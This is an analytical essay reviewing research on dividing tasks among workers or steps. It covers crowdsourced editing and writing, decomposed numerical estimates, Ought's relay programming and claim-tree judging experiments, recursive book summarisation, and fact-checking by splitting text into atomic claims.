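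The evaluation is good evidence that a crowd can produce usable edits even when almost half of its raw suggestions are bad. But it did not compare the crowd with one careful person proofreading the same paragraphs for the same money, an average of $3.40 per paragraph, so it is weaker evidence that dividing the work is better than giving it to one competent editor. Bernstein and colleagues also thought that dividing the work might frustrate skilled workers, who could no longer make large changes.

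### An article made from 36 small jobs

Aniket Kittur, a crowdsourcing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noted in a commentary on Soylent that no worker had to edit, or even read, the whole document. He also noted that quality could suffer when a change affected separate but related passages (Kittur, 2015). A few years earlier, he and three colleagues had tried a more ambitious task with CrowdForge, a system for having a crowd write a document from scratch.

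CrowdForge has three kinds of subtask, borrowed from a method for spreading computation over many machines. A *partition* task divides the job, a *map* task does the same kind of work on each piece, and a *reduce* task merges the results. For an article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline with headings such as "Getting there" (partition). For each heading, several workers each submitted one fact with a link to its source (map). Another worker turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph (reduce), and the program then joined the paragraphs end to end.

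The designers made five articles this way. Each took 36 small jobs on average and cost $3.26. For comparison, they paid eight individual workers $3.05 each to write a whole article. Fifteen new workers then rated each article from 1 to 5 on its use of facts, spelling and grammar, structure and overall appeal.

| | Divided among workers | Written by one worker |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 5 | 8 |
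| Average payment per article | $3.26 | $3.05 |
| Average length (words) | 658 | 393 |
| Average rating | 4.01 | 3.75 |

Simple English Wikipedia's article on New York scored 3.95. The divided articles' ratings also varied less (p = 0.03), mostly because fewer were bad. This matters if reliability means avoiding very bad results rather than raising the average.

Unlike Soylent's evaluation, this experiment compared the two approaches at nearly equal cost, which is a strength. But it covered only 13 articles, and the difference in average ratings was only just significant (p = 0.05). The articles written in parts were also two thirds longer, which may be why raters preferred them. Raters judged how well an article seemed to use facts, but nobody reported checking whether the facts were true, so the experiment measured perceived quality rather than accuracy.

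Each divided article depended on an outline by a single worker, and in one of the five, a bad outline damaged everything built on it. The designers therefore tested whether merging several outlines would help. They collected 20 outlines for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and had 20 new workers each combine three of them. When other workers chose between an original outline and a merged one, they preferred the merged one 61% of the time.

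The designers took this as a sign that merging can work better than voting, but the experiment didn't compare the two. If everyone agreed on which outlines were better, the best of three would also beat a fourth chosen at random 75% of the time. The figure would be lower with real workers, whose judgements are noisy, but only a direct test could show whether it would fall below 61%.

Dividing a task sometimes gets it done when no one person will do all of it. CrowdForge also produced a table comparing cars for a suburban family. One worker listed criteria such as safety, another listed cars, and others found facts for each cell and summarised them. The table took 54 jobs and cost $3.70. The designers could not get any individual to make a similar table, even for more than they had paid the whole group.

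### Guessing a number from its factors

Psychologists tested decomposition on people long before crowdsourcing existed. They often used factual questions because they could look up the right answers in an almanac. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave such questions to 151 students. About half directly estimated how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The other half estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those families with a Polaroid, the packs each owner used in a year, and the share of the film that was colour.

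Suppose a student estimates that there are 200 million people, with four to a family, which makes 50 million families. The student's next two estimates, 80% and 25%, leave 10 million families with a Polaroid. At six packs each, those families use 60 million packs, and if 75% of the packs are colour, that makes 45 million colour packs. The right answer was 51 million.

Armstrong and colleagues measured error by comparing the estimate with the true value and dividing the larger by the smaller, so an estimate of half or twice the true value has an error factor of 2. They ran the film question on three groups of students. Dividing the question into parts reduced the median error factor from 21.1 to 2.1 in one group, from 10.2 to 7.0 in another, and from 5.1 to 2.7 in the third. Across all the questions, it gave worse estimates in only one of 13 comparisons, and only slightly worse there. It was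 particularly good at preventing huge errors. When the students estimated American tobacco production, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the divided ones. But it hardly helped with the number of families in the country, which students could already guess fairly well.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that division helps only with very large numbers that people are unsure about. They put ten questions to 280 people, and again some answered directly while others estimated the factors. These were the average error factors:

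| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Direct estimate | Divided estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest (bushels) | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area (square miles) | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made in a year (pairs) | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Men's trousers made in a year (pairs) | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
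| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Dividing the question clearly improved the estimates for accidents, wheat, area and the coin, though the coin result goes against the hypothesis. It made the estimate for Argentine immigrants far worse. Chance could explain the other five differences. The case that division harms estimates of ordinary numbers therefore depends heavily on the immigrant question.

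MacGregor and Armstrong report "approximately a 20-fold improvement" for the six large numbers, but they subtracted one error factor from the other, which lets the worst direct guesses dominate. Dividing the factors is more natural and gives a typical improvement of four to five times. Also by division, estimates of the four small numbers became 1.5 to 2 times worse.

MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed an experiment that MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic had published in 1988. For six questions about large numbers on which people disagreed widely, the typical error factor was 99 when people estimated the answer directly and 3.0 when they estimated it in parts. These figures measure the error in a group's average answer. Averaging did not correct the direct estimates because most people were wrong in the same direction. For five questions about smaller numbers on which people roughly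 agreed, the error factor rose from 1.8 for direct estimates to 2.3 for estimates made in parts. MacGregor and Armstrong chose the cut-offs for these two groups of questions after the data had been collected, so the reanalysis is more useful for suggesting the hypothesis than for testing it.

### Why errors in the factors multiply

If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. Whether splitting a task into parts helps depends on how large the errors in the parts are and whether they cancel.

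Suppose people estimate a quantity by multiplying four numbers, and they are typically wrong by a factor of 2 on each. If all four errors go the same way, the answer is wrong by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of 2^√4, or 4. This is because the errors add up on a logarithmic scale, where the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. In both cases, splitting the estimate helps someone whose direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 93 and hurts someone whose direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 1.2.

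The question about Argentine immigrants failed on both counts. MacGregor and Armstrong found that people disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, and that the errors in the parts were not independent. One part was the population of the United States, which people typically misjudged by a factor of two, although anyone doing this in practice could look it up.

The pattern in the table may have a simpler explanation. People's direct guesses at very large numbers tend to be too low, and multiplying several factors seems to push estimates up. This helps when the direct guess was too low and does harm otherwise. The middle half of the direct guesses for men's trousers ran from 1 million to 100 million, all below the correct 124 million, while the middle half of the divided estimates ran from about 117 million to 3.4 billion. For Argentine immigrants, the direct guesses ran from about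 2,000 to 20,000, which included the correct 2,800, while the divided estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000.

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found that people who estimated quantities directly tended to go too low, while people who broke the estimate into parts tended to go too high. Overall, breaking up the estimate did not significantly change accuracy, nor did it matter whether the experimenters supplied the parts or people chose their own.

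Some ways of recombining estimates don't multiply the errors. To judge a team's chance of winning, a person can estimate the chance of rain, the chance of winning if it rains and the chance of winning if it doesn't. The answer is the average of the two chances of winning, weighted by how likely rain is. If both chances of winning are ten percentage points too high, the answer is also ten points too high. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments that used this method on 32 general-knowledge questions. Business students gave more accurate probabilities with it than when they answered directly, and were more consistent when they answered the same questions again.

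Groups may benefit as well. In a preregistered experiment in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, 60 groups of four people discussed their estimates before agreeing on an answer. Groups told to break the problem into smaller estimates did better than groups told to share their first guesses and combine them however they liked.

People can also divide a problem to check someone else's answer, which is closer to what they do with an AI's work. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to check numbers they were given this way. The participants learned to build complete and useful divisions of their own, but using a false belief in one part could seriously bias their conclusion.

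Even where dividing a task helps, it mainly removes enormous errors. Across MacGregor and Armstrong's ten questions, only 9% of divided estimates came within 10% of the right answer, compared with 11% of direct ones. People who divided the question expected about 33% of their answers to be that close, and people who answered directly expected 39%. Programming students were similarly overconfident in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*. They gave ranges for how long a project would take them, and almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails. Estimating the subtasks separately did not make the ranges more realistic.

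*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research which found that few studies had compared forecasts divided into parts with a control group. According to the review, dividing a forecast can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra judgements tire people out.

### Tasks that were easy to divide

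Most of these experiments used tasks that people already knew how to divide. For example, a total is a sum of prices, and enough comparisons determine an order. The researchers could also check the answers against a clear standard, such as a receipt, a recording or an almanac. Combining the answers was easy, since a program could sort the lines or multiply the factors. CrowdForge's articles fit this description least well, because a worker chose the headings and the standard was readers' opinions. They also provide the weakest evidence that dividing the task improved accuracy.

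Some of the doctor's drug review fits it too. Copying the number of deaths within 90 days from each of 40 trials is a lot like adding up a receipt. Deciding whether the 40 trials are similar enough to pool is different, because the answer can't be looked up and a worker who sees only one trial can't judge how it differs from the other 39.

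## What goes wrong when each worker sees only one part?

From September to November 2018, researchers working with Ought tested factored cognition on problems that nobody had divided in advance. Programmers solved them in relay, each working for ten minutes before handing the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The organisers published the results in 2020.

### Ten minutes each

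The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematics and a working program. A simple example is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The players shared one document for notes and one editor for code, and a relay ended when someone found an answer the website accepted.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. On a fifth, "A Scoop of Blancmange", their answer was off by 0.00000001.

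The organisers ran no rigorous comparison with solo work, and concluded only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient. They thought that one player would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would be enough for 32 problems. This calculation is biased against the relay, because its 48 hours were split into 288 turns across 40 problems, or about seven turns each, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players. The players were also new to dividing problems this way and might have improved with practice.

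The longest chain had 41 players. In their problem, "Pandigital Step Numbers", they had to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, as in 9876543210. Their program tracked which digits each number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The program therefore left out 9876543210, because its only 9 is the first digit. The faulty line was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the failure.

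The line is valid code, and a program containing it can run normally and print a believable number. The website shows only that the answer is wrong. To find the bug, a player has to know that the problem requires all ten digits, that the program uses the checklist to test for this, and that the first digit has to be ticked. Someone who had worked on the program for an hour might spot the bug quickly, but a new player had to read the problem, the notes and the code first, which left little of the ten minutes.

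The players lost context because they did not have time to absorb the problem, the notes and the code, although they could all open them. One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took this player's whole turn.

In a relay, each new player has to catch up before adding to the work. Suppose a problem needs 40 minutes of productive work, each turn lasts ten minutes, and catching up takes six. Each turn then adds four productive minutes, so the relay takes ten turns, or 100 minutes. If catching up takes eight minutes, the relay takes 200 minutes. If it takes ten, the relay never finishes, however many people join. Notes and code tend to accumulate, which makes catching up take longer, so a relay can make good progress at first and then stall.

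The player who described the ten-page document made the most progress when there was a clear next step. In one problem about prime numbers, earlier players had worked out that they needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can write such a test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, and can check it on numbers such as 97, which is prime, and 91, which isn't. But whoever defines a subtask like this still has to understand the problem well enough to know that the program needs it.

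Players also started labelling their notes and crossing out parts that others could ignore. On one problem, they spent several turns tidying the document and writing down next steps. One organiser came to think that anyone designing a subtask should first decide what result it has to return.

Writing longer notes does not fully solve the problem. Catherine Cramton, a management researcher, studied 13 teams whose members worked in different places and identified five ways they failed to share knowledge. Michael Bernstein, who led the work on Soylent, reproduces her summary in lecture slides (Bernstein, in *Crowdsourcing*). One of the five was a failure to communicate and remember context. Another was difficulty recognising which information mattered, which a longer document can make worse.

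### When the workers write the plan

In Turkomatic, dividing the task was a separate paid job. Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann (2012) designed it so that a *requester*, the person who wants the work done, could describe a large job in ordinary language and leave the planning to the crowd. Workers kept splitting the job until each piece was worth its price. Other workers then checked the results and merged them into a single answer.

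Kulkarni and colleagues found that planning by the crowd was only partly successful without supervision. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to a lack of context, since workers who have to make their own plans don't always know enough about the job to plan well. It cites Turkomatic as a case where this led to inconsistent or illogical changes.

If the doctor from the drug review gave her question to such a system, one worker might split it into "effectiveness", "side effects" and "price", although she only wants to know about relapse. Two of the three branches would be useless, but the workers in them couldn't tell, because "list the side effects" is a sensible task. A checker who saw only that task and its result couldn't tell either.

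Early mistakes also affect more work. If a job is split into three parts, and every part is split into three twice more, the result is 27 small tasks. A bad first split can spoil all 27, whereas one at the last stage spoils three. This happened on a smaller scale in CrowdForge, where one worker's bad outline damaged a whole article.

Turkomatic also let the requester watch the plan develop, rewrite tasks and solutions, and ask for new solutions to particular subtasks. Kulkarni and colleagues found that these interventions improved quality substantially. This makes sense, because only the requester is certain to know what the whole job is for. But supervising takes up some of the time the requester hoped to save. We also can't credit the improvement to better planning alone, since a requester who rewrites a poor solution is doing part of the work.

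### Experts with a fixed plan

Turkomatic's workers had neither the context nor special training in planning. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues instead hired professionals online and gave them a plan.

A *flash team* works through a series of "blocks". Each block specifies what the worker receives, what they must produce, what expertise they need and who is responsible for the result. To turn a rough sketch of an app into a prototype, for example, a designer draws a simple mockup, a researcher lists its usability problems, and the designer revises it. A developer then builds the software, the researcher tests it with at least three users, and the developer fixes the problems they find. Some blocks can overlap, so the designer can start fixing the first problems while the researcher is still looking for more.

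Retelny and colleagues randomly assigned 22 experts to six teams and had each team build a party-planning app from the same sketch. Three teams received the plan. The other three had the same chat window and shared folder but had to organise the work themselves.

| | Teams given a plan | Teams that made their own |
|---|---|---|
| Average working time | 13 h 2 min | 23 h 47 min |
| Fastest team | 11 h 2 min | 14 h 30 min |
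| Slowest team | 14 h 13 min | 29 h 20 min |
| Average cost | $264 | $455 |

All three teams with a plan used fewer working hours than any of the three teams without one. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six teams get a plan, and only one of them picks the three that used the fewest hours, so the p-value was 0.05, the lowest this test can give with six teams. All six apps were good enough, so the experiment is evidence that the plan saved effort, but not that it made the result more accurate.

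The plan helped partly because it assigned every necessary step to someone. The self-managed teams combined steps that should have been separate, or did them in the wrong order. For example, they ran the final user test on the simple mockup, and nobody evaluated the actual software. Some members also invented work while they waited for a colleague, especially designers, who had less to do. Designers in the self-managed teams spent an average of 7 hours 20 minutes on the project, compared with 2 hours 59 minutes in the teams with a plan.

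However, developing a small app from a sketch is a familiar process, and the researchers could list its steps in advance. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) were less optimistic about fixed plans for complex work. They examined chat logs, surveys, activity logs and finished work from 22 people in six web-development teams. The 2014 experiment had the same number of people and teams, so these may be the same teams. They found that the plans helped people coordinate but often prevented them from adapting when the work called for it.

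1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a page of study notes that appears to summarise this research, describes two ways this happens. Workers who saw a better approach could not adopt it within the plan, and workers concentrated on their own step instead of the final product. Suppose a developer realises that the app needs a screen that isn't in the mockup. The designer has already finished, no block covers the new screen, and the developer's own block only calls for building what the mockup shows. The developer can then follow the instructions exactly and still deliver an app without a screen it needs.

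Removing the plan does not clearly help. 1Cademy's *Workflows Minimize Coordination Challenges* describes teams that had roles but no early plan. They broke down in confusion, and people later in the process had to deal with other members' bad decisions. In the 2014 experiment, a self-managed team that did not coordinate at all found the project extremely frustrating.

### Letting the plan change

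Valentine and colleagues first tried flash teams for more open-ended projects. They report that the teams "kept failing" because nobody could fully divide the goals in advance. They therefore designed *flash organisations*, which keep defined roles and a chain of command but allow people to change the plan during the project.

The method comes from software development. Any member can copy the current plan and edit the copy, for example by adding a task, creating a role or moving someone to another team. The member then sends the edits to the person one level up, who accepts or rejects them. If the change creates a new role, the system advertises it to workers who have already passed a skills test. The median time to fill a role this way was about 14 minutes.

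Valentine and colleagues gave three leaders from outside their research group a budget and six weeks each. One was a medical student who wanted an app for ambulance crews to send reports on injured patients to the hospital. He hired an Android developer to draw up a plan. She brought in a team of interface designers and, later, two developers to build the screens. But nobody had the job of building the back end, the part that receives and stores the reports. Many team members noticed that they could not continue without it, and the leader hired three people to build it.

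Checking every subtask would not have revealed this gap, because no subtask covered the back end. A checker could compare a screen with its description and correctly approve it without noticing that the back end was missing. People noticed because their own work depended on it.

Partway through the same project, the student began to wonder whether the app complied with HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. This gap was less visible, because an app can work well without complying and developers may never run into the problem. The online labour market had no HIPAA specialist, so the student hired a web security engineer in Egypt to learn the rules and put him in touch with a compliance officer at the local university.

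Testing the app with users also changed the plan. Their feedback showed that the design had to cover more serious injuries, so the team leads added 15 tasks for designing, building and testing a new version. The team couldn't have planned these tasks at the start because it had to build a prototype to learn that they were needed.

Another project produced a storytelling card game. Its leaders hired 12 poets to write short poems for the cards, then realised they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet to make the poems into a coherent set. Nobody can judge whether a set is consistent by looking at one poem. Comparing the 40 trials in the drug review is a similar problem.

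The third project, a website for planning workshops at the consulting firm Accenture, started with vague requirements. Feedback on its prototype led to a redesign and delayed the work. The leader hired more developers but later worried about the budget and deadline, and the teams settled for a less ambitious version.

The three organisations together employed 93 online workers, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. Members proposed 566 changes to the plans, or about one for every six hours of work. Team leads made 68% of these proposals. They were in the middle of the hierarchy, where they saw more than one person's work but were still close to the details. The paper's text attributes 22.4% of the proposals to ordinary workers and 9.4% to the overall leaders, but the figures for each project imply that these two numbers have been switched. In the ambulance project, ordinary workers proposed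 no changes through the system.

All three leaders were satisfied, and outside experts rated the products acceptable. This is evidence that crowds organised this way can complete open-ended projects, and Valentine and colleagues set out to test only that. They had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether a flash organisation makes fewer mistakes than a conventional team with the same budget. The projects cost between $6,650 and $46,191. Some workers thought the leaders should have planned more carefully and changed less.

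In a talk, Bernstein describes open-ended, complex goals as "fundamentally incompatible" with defining every action in advance (Bernstein (2017), in *In A Flash*). Bernstein does not claim that such goals cannot be divided, which is a separate dispute. The leaders of the three organisations did divide their projects, but they could not have listed all 639 tasks on the first day.

### What a handover leaves out

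A flexible plan lets a team add a missing task, but whoever takes it on still has to catch up on the project. The flash organisations often rehired people who had already worked on the project, even though they could have hired someone new for every task, partly because returning workers needed less introduction.

People who have worked together before may also do better work. Bernstein describes an experiment in which online workers wrote advertisements for projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. Some teams kept the same members from task to task, and others had new members each time. By the fifth task, people were twice as likely to click on the advertisements written by the stable teams (p < 0.01). The experiment measured how appealing the advertisements were, not how accurate, but it suggests that teammates learn things together that they would lose by changing teams.

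Strangers have the advantage of being less likely to share the previous worker's mistakes. Soylent used this by barring workers from verifying paragraphs they had helped rewrite. In the drug review, a person who reads all 40 trials may notice that one defines relapse differently. But if that person misunderstands the definition the review needs, they may make the same error 40 times. A new reader could catch the error, provided they know which definition the doctor wanted.

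## Can people judge a long argument or document by checking its parts?

A checker can lack context just as a worker can. In January 2020, Ought published an experiment with an extreme version of this problem, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument.

### One step per judge

The arguments were about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An Ought employee read a whole review and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The employee had to be at least 90% sure either that the claim was true or that it was false. Either way, they argued for it with several subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second person who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step. Ought called the result a claim tree.

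The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step. Ought then applied the weakest-link rule, so a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgements on 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each claim came in three versions: by itself, with quotations attached directly to it (one step), and as a full tree (about four steps). Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right.

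To turn several estimates into one verdict on a step, Ought had to decide which estimate to use and how high it had to be. The results for full trees depended heavily on this choice:

| Estimate used for each step | Minimum to pass | Share of accepted claims that were true (precision) | Share of true claims accepted (recall) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
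| Close to the lowest | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The 69% is less impressive than it looks because Ought searched for the best settings after collecting the data. When Ought ran the same search for judges who saw only the claim, they scored 100% precision and 55% accuracy, although they were guessing. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate.

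The one-step version is the more useful comparison because a single judge saw all the evidence offered for the claim. It reached 65% with its own fitted settings, and Ought says the results don't show whether the one-step and full-tree versions differ. So the experiment is some evidence that quotations help people judge a claim about a text they haven't read, but very little evidence that dividing the argument further helps. Nobody tested judges who saw a whole tree at once. The full trees also had two small advantages: some of their judges had more text to use, and staff had instructions to pick claims that suited a full tree.

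### Evidence that wasn't there

Ought lists nine false claims that the judges accepted under the 25th-percentile settings. In eight of these cases, the judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One of these claims was about a film that China had banned. According to the claim, the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. The tree had four subclaims:

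1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The fourth quotation is about the film, while the claim is about the film's political statement, a difference that is easy to miss. The reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The person writing rebuttals had read the review and could have explained this in a sentence, but the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation can show what a review leaves out. Ought suggests letting rebutters make their own claims, which it had not yet tried.

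The judges of that step could in principle have spotted the gap, since they could see all four subclaims. The judges in another tree had much less chance of spotting the error. The claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the reviewer was quoted calling them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but meant that they were immature adults. One of the activists was a college graduate, but such clues were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the judges saw at most 200 characters of rebuttal. Because the mistake came from context loss, more careful judges would probably have made it too.

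### What the weakest-link rule costs

At the same settings, the judges rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed to eight of these rejections. In six, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a few quotations. One review, for example, spent a paragraph on the small humiliations that a character called Ruth suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole suggests that the film is good, but no single sentence in it does.

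Even with well-built trees, the weakest-link rule rejects many sound arguments. Suppose judges wrongly reject a valid step 10% of the time, independently from step to step. A sound argument with five steps then passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Longer arguments do much worse:

| Steps in the argument | Chance that a sound argument passes | Error rate per step at which 90% of sound arguments would pass |
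|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.5% |

In return, the rule is good at stopping bad arguments. If one of the five steps is flawed and judges notice the flaw 70% of the time, the argument gets through only 20% of the time. Without any false alarms it would get through 30% of the time, so some of the rule's success comes from rejecting bad arguments for the wrong reason. (An argument built so that no single step looks wrong is another matter.)

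Adding judges can reduce or increase false alarms, depending on how their judgements are combined. If three independent judges decide each step by majority vote, the 10% error rate falls to 2.8%, and 87% of sound five-step arguments pass. But Ought's best settings used an estimate close to the lowest one. A full tree received about 32 judgements, and a single very low one could be enough to make it fail, so under that rule each extra judge makes a sound argument less likely to pass. The 42% recall is consistent with each step's panel rejecting about 19% of valid steps, but this is a rough estimate because some of the rejected steps really were faulty.

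*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the problem more generally. It compares one check of a whole claim with a series of local checks that share the same total effort. Each local check gets less effort, and a true claim has to pass all of them, so the local checks may have to be more reliable than the single check they replace. In the five-step example, five judges who were each wrong 10% of the time would together reject 41% of sound arguments. A person who read the whole argument once could wrongly reject the same share and do as well on sound arguments. Dividing the argument is therefore worthwhile only if the small steps are much easier to judge than the whole.

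### Judging a summary of a book nobody has read

OpenAI was training a model to summarise novels, but people needed over 12 hours on average to read a novel before they could judge a summary of it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had the model summarise parts of a book and then summarise those summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book.

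A program cut each novel into passages, about 200 on average, and a version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, summarised each one. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries and the model summarised the result. They repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries it had written. They compared a summary only with the text it was made from, which was a page or two of the book at the lowest level and a set of earlier summaries at higher levels. Reading a whole book took more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks.

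For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6 more than 5% of the time and a 5 more than 15% of the time. Human summaries sometimes received those scores too, but the model's were much worse on average.

The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the process. People who gave feedback on the upper levels checked each summary against its input, which could already be wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Anyone checking the next level up would approve a summary that repeated this mistake, because it would match the input.

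Details also disappear as summaries are themselves summarised. Most books needed four rounds of summarising. If each round keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail reaches the final summary only 41% of the time, even though each round looks fairly good by itself. Some details never get past the first round. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds through a novel in hints, each too small for a chapter summary to include. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. Readers complained that summaries mixed up characters, missed the point of the story, and read like lists of events.

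The arrangement does make it easier to check an isolated fact, because a person can trace it through the summaries to the original passage. This doesn't help with a missing fact. Wu and colleagues wanted people and models to consult the original text at every level, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can take in far more, but people still need about 12 hours to read a novel.

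### Splitting a text into single facts

The same idea is now common in automated fact-checking. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people. A language model broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of facts that Wikipedia supports.

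The share of facts that were supported was 42% for InstructGPT, 58% for ChatGPT and 71% for Perplexity, which could search the web. These systems are long out of date, but the reason for splitting biographies into individual facts still applies. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 facts, so nearly all of the biographies would have failed if every fact had to be true. Even single sentences were often too coarse to judge as true or false, since 40% of ChatGPT's mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

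A checker can also wrongly accept a sentence that is only partly true. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how this happens when a model compares a three-part claim with evidence that supports two parts and contradicts the third. The support can outweigh the contradiction, so the model accepts the whole claim. In one biomedical example, the model caught the wrong part, which was about the degeneration of a type of neuron, only when it judged that part separately. Splitting the claim isn't enough if the final verdict follows the majority of the parts, because the claim would still pass by two to one. The paper describes a majority vote in one place and, in another, a rule that rejects a claim if any part is refuted. Only the second rule would catch this error.

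Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. With a suitable checker, its overall scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. ChatGPT judged single facts better than a smaller model did, but it mostly erred by accepting facts that Wikipedia didn't support. The smaller model erred in both directions, so its mistakes cancelled out in the overall score. Someone who wants to correct a biography needs accurate verdicts on the individual facts, which an accurate overall score doesn't guarantee.

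### When splitting makes the checker worse

Tests of whether splitting improves the final verdict have had mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a specialised checking model of the same name, found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and gave specialised checkers no consistent benefit, while costing two to four times as much. To find out why results vary, Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, had several models check claims from Wikipedia and answers by ChatGPT, either whole or split by one of three methods. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

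| Text | Checker | Checked whole | Checked in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2–56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1–76.8% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3–59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9–67.3% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. The harm is clearer than the help, because the largest loss is almost nine points while no gain is much above two. Most of the gains were among checkers that were barely better than guessing.

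Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. A checker is more accurate on a simple statement than on a complicated one, but every extra statement is another chance to retrieve the wrong evidence, and the splitting itself can go wrong. Suppose a search returns bad evidence 5% of the time, and bad evidence always leads to a wrong verdict. A strong checker that is otherwise right about 80% of whole texts scores 76%. If splitting a text into four raises the 80% to 90%, at least one of the four searches returns bad evidence 18.5% of the time, and the score falls to 73%. If splitting raises a weak checker from 60% to 80%, its score rises from 57% to 65%. These numbers are only illustrative, because Hu and colleagues did not measure the sources of error separately.

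The best number of pieces also depends on the length of the text. In another test, they joined one to nine sentences from a chatbot's answers and had a model split each text into a fixed number of pieces. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 when the checker got the whole sentence to 0.85 when it got nine pieces. For six sentences, F1 rose from 0.68 with the whole text to 0.79 with two pieces, then fell back to 0.68 with nine. The best number of pieces was never higher than the number of sentences.

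Some of the damage comes from splitting the text badly. One method took a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, and produced the statement "One factor is its performance in combat situations." Nobody can check that without knowing which aircraft it refers to, or what it is a factor in. Another method dropped the sentence. Splitting can also add claims that the original didn't make. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that for one method, the original claim supported only 86% of the subclaims. Checking the other 14% could turn up errors that the writer never made.

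These faults can be partly fixed. When Hu and colleagues had a model review its own split for such errors and try again, GPT-4o-mini's worst score on ChatGPT's answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its score on whole answers. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends deleting any subclaim that the original doesn't support.

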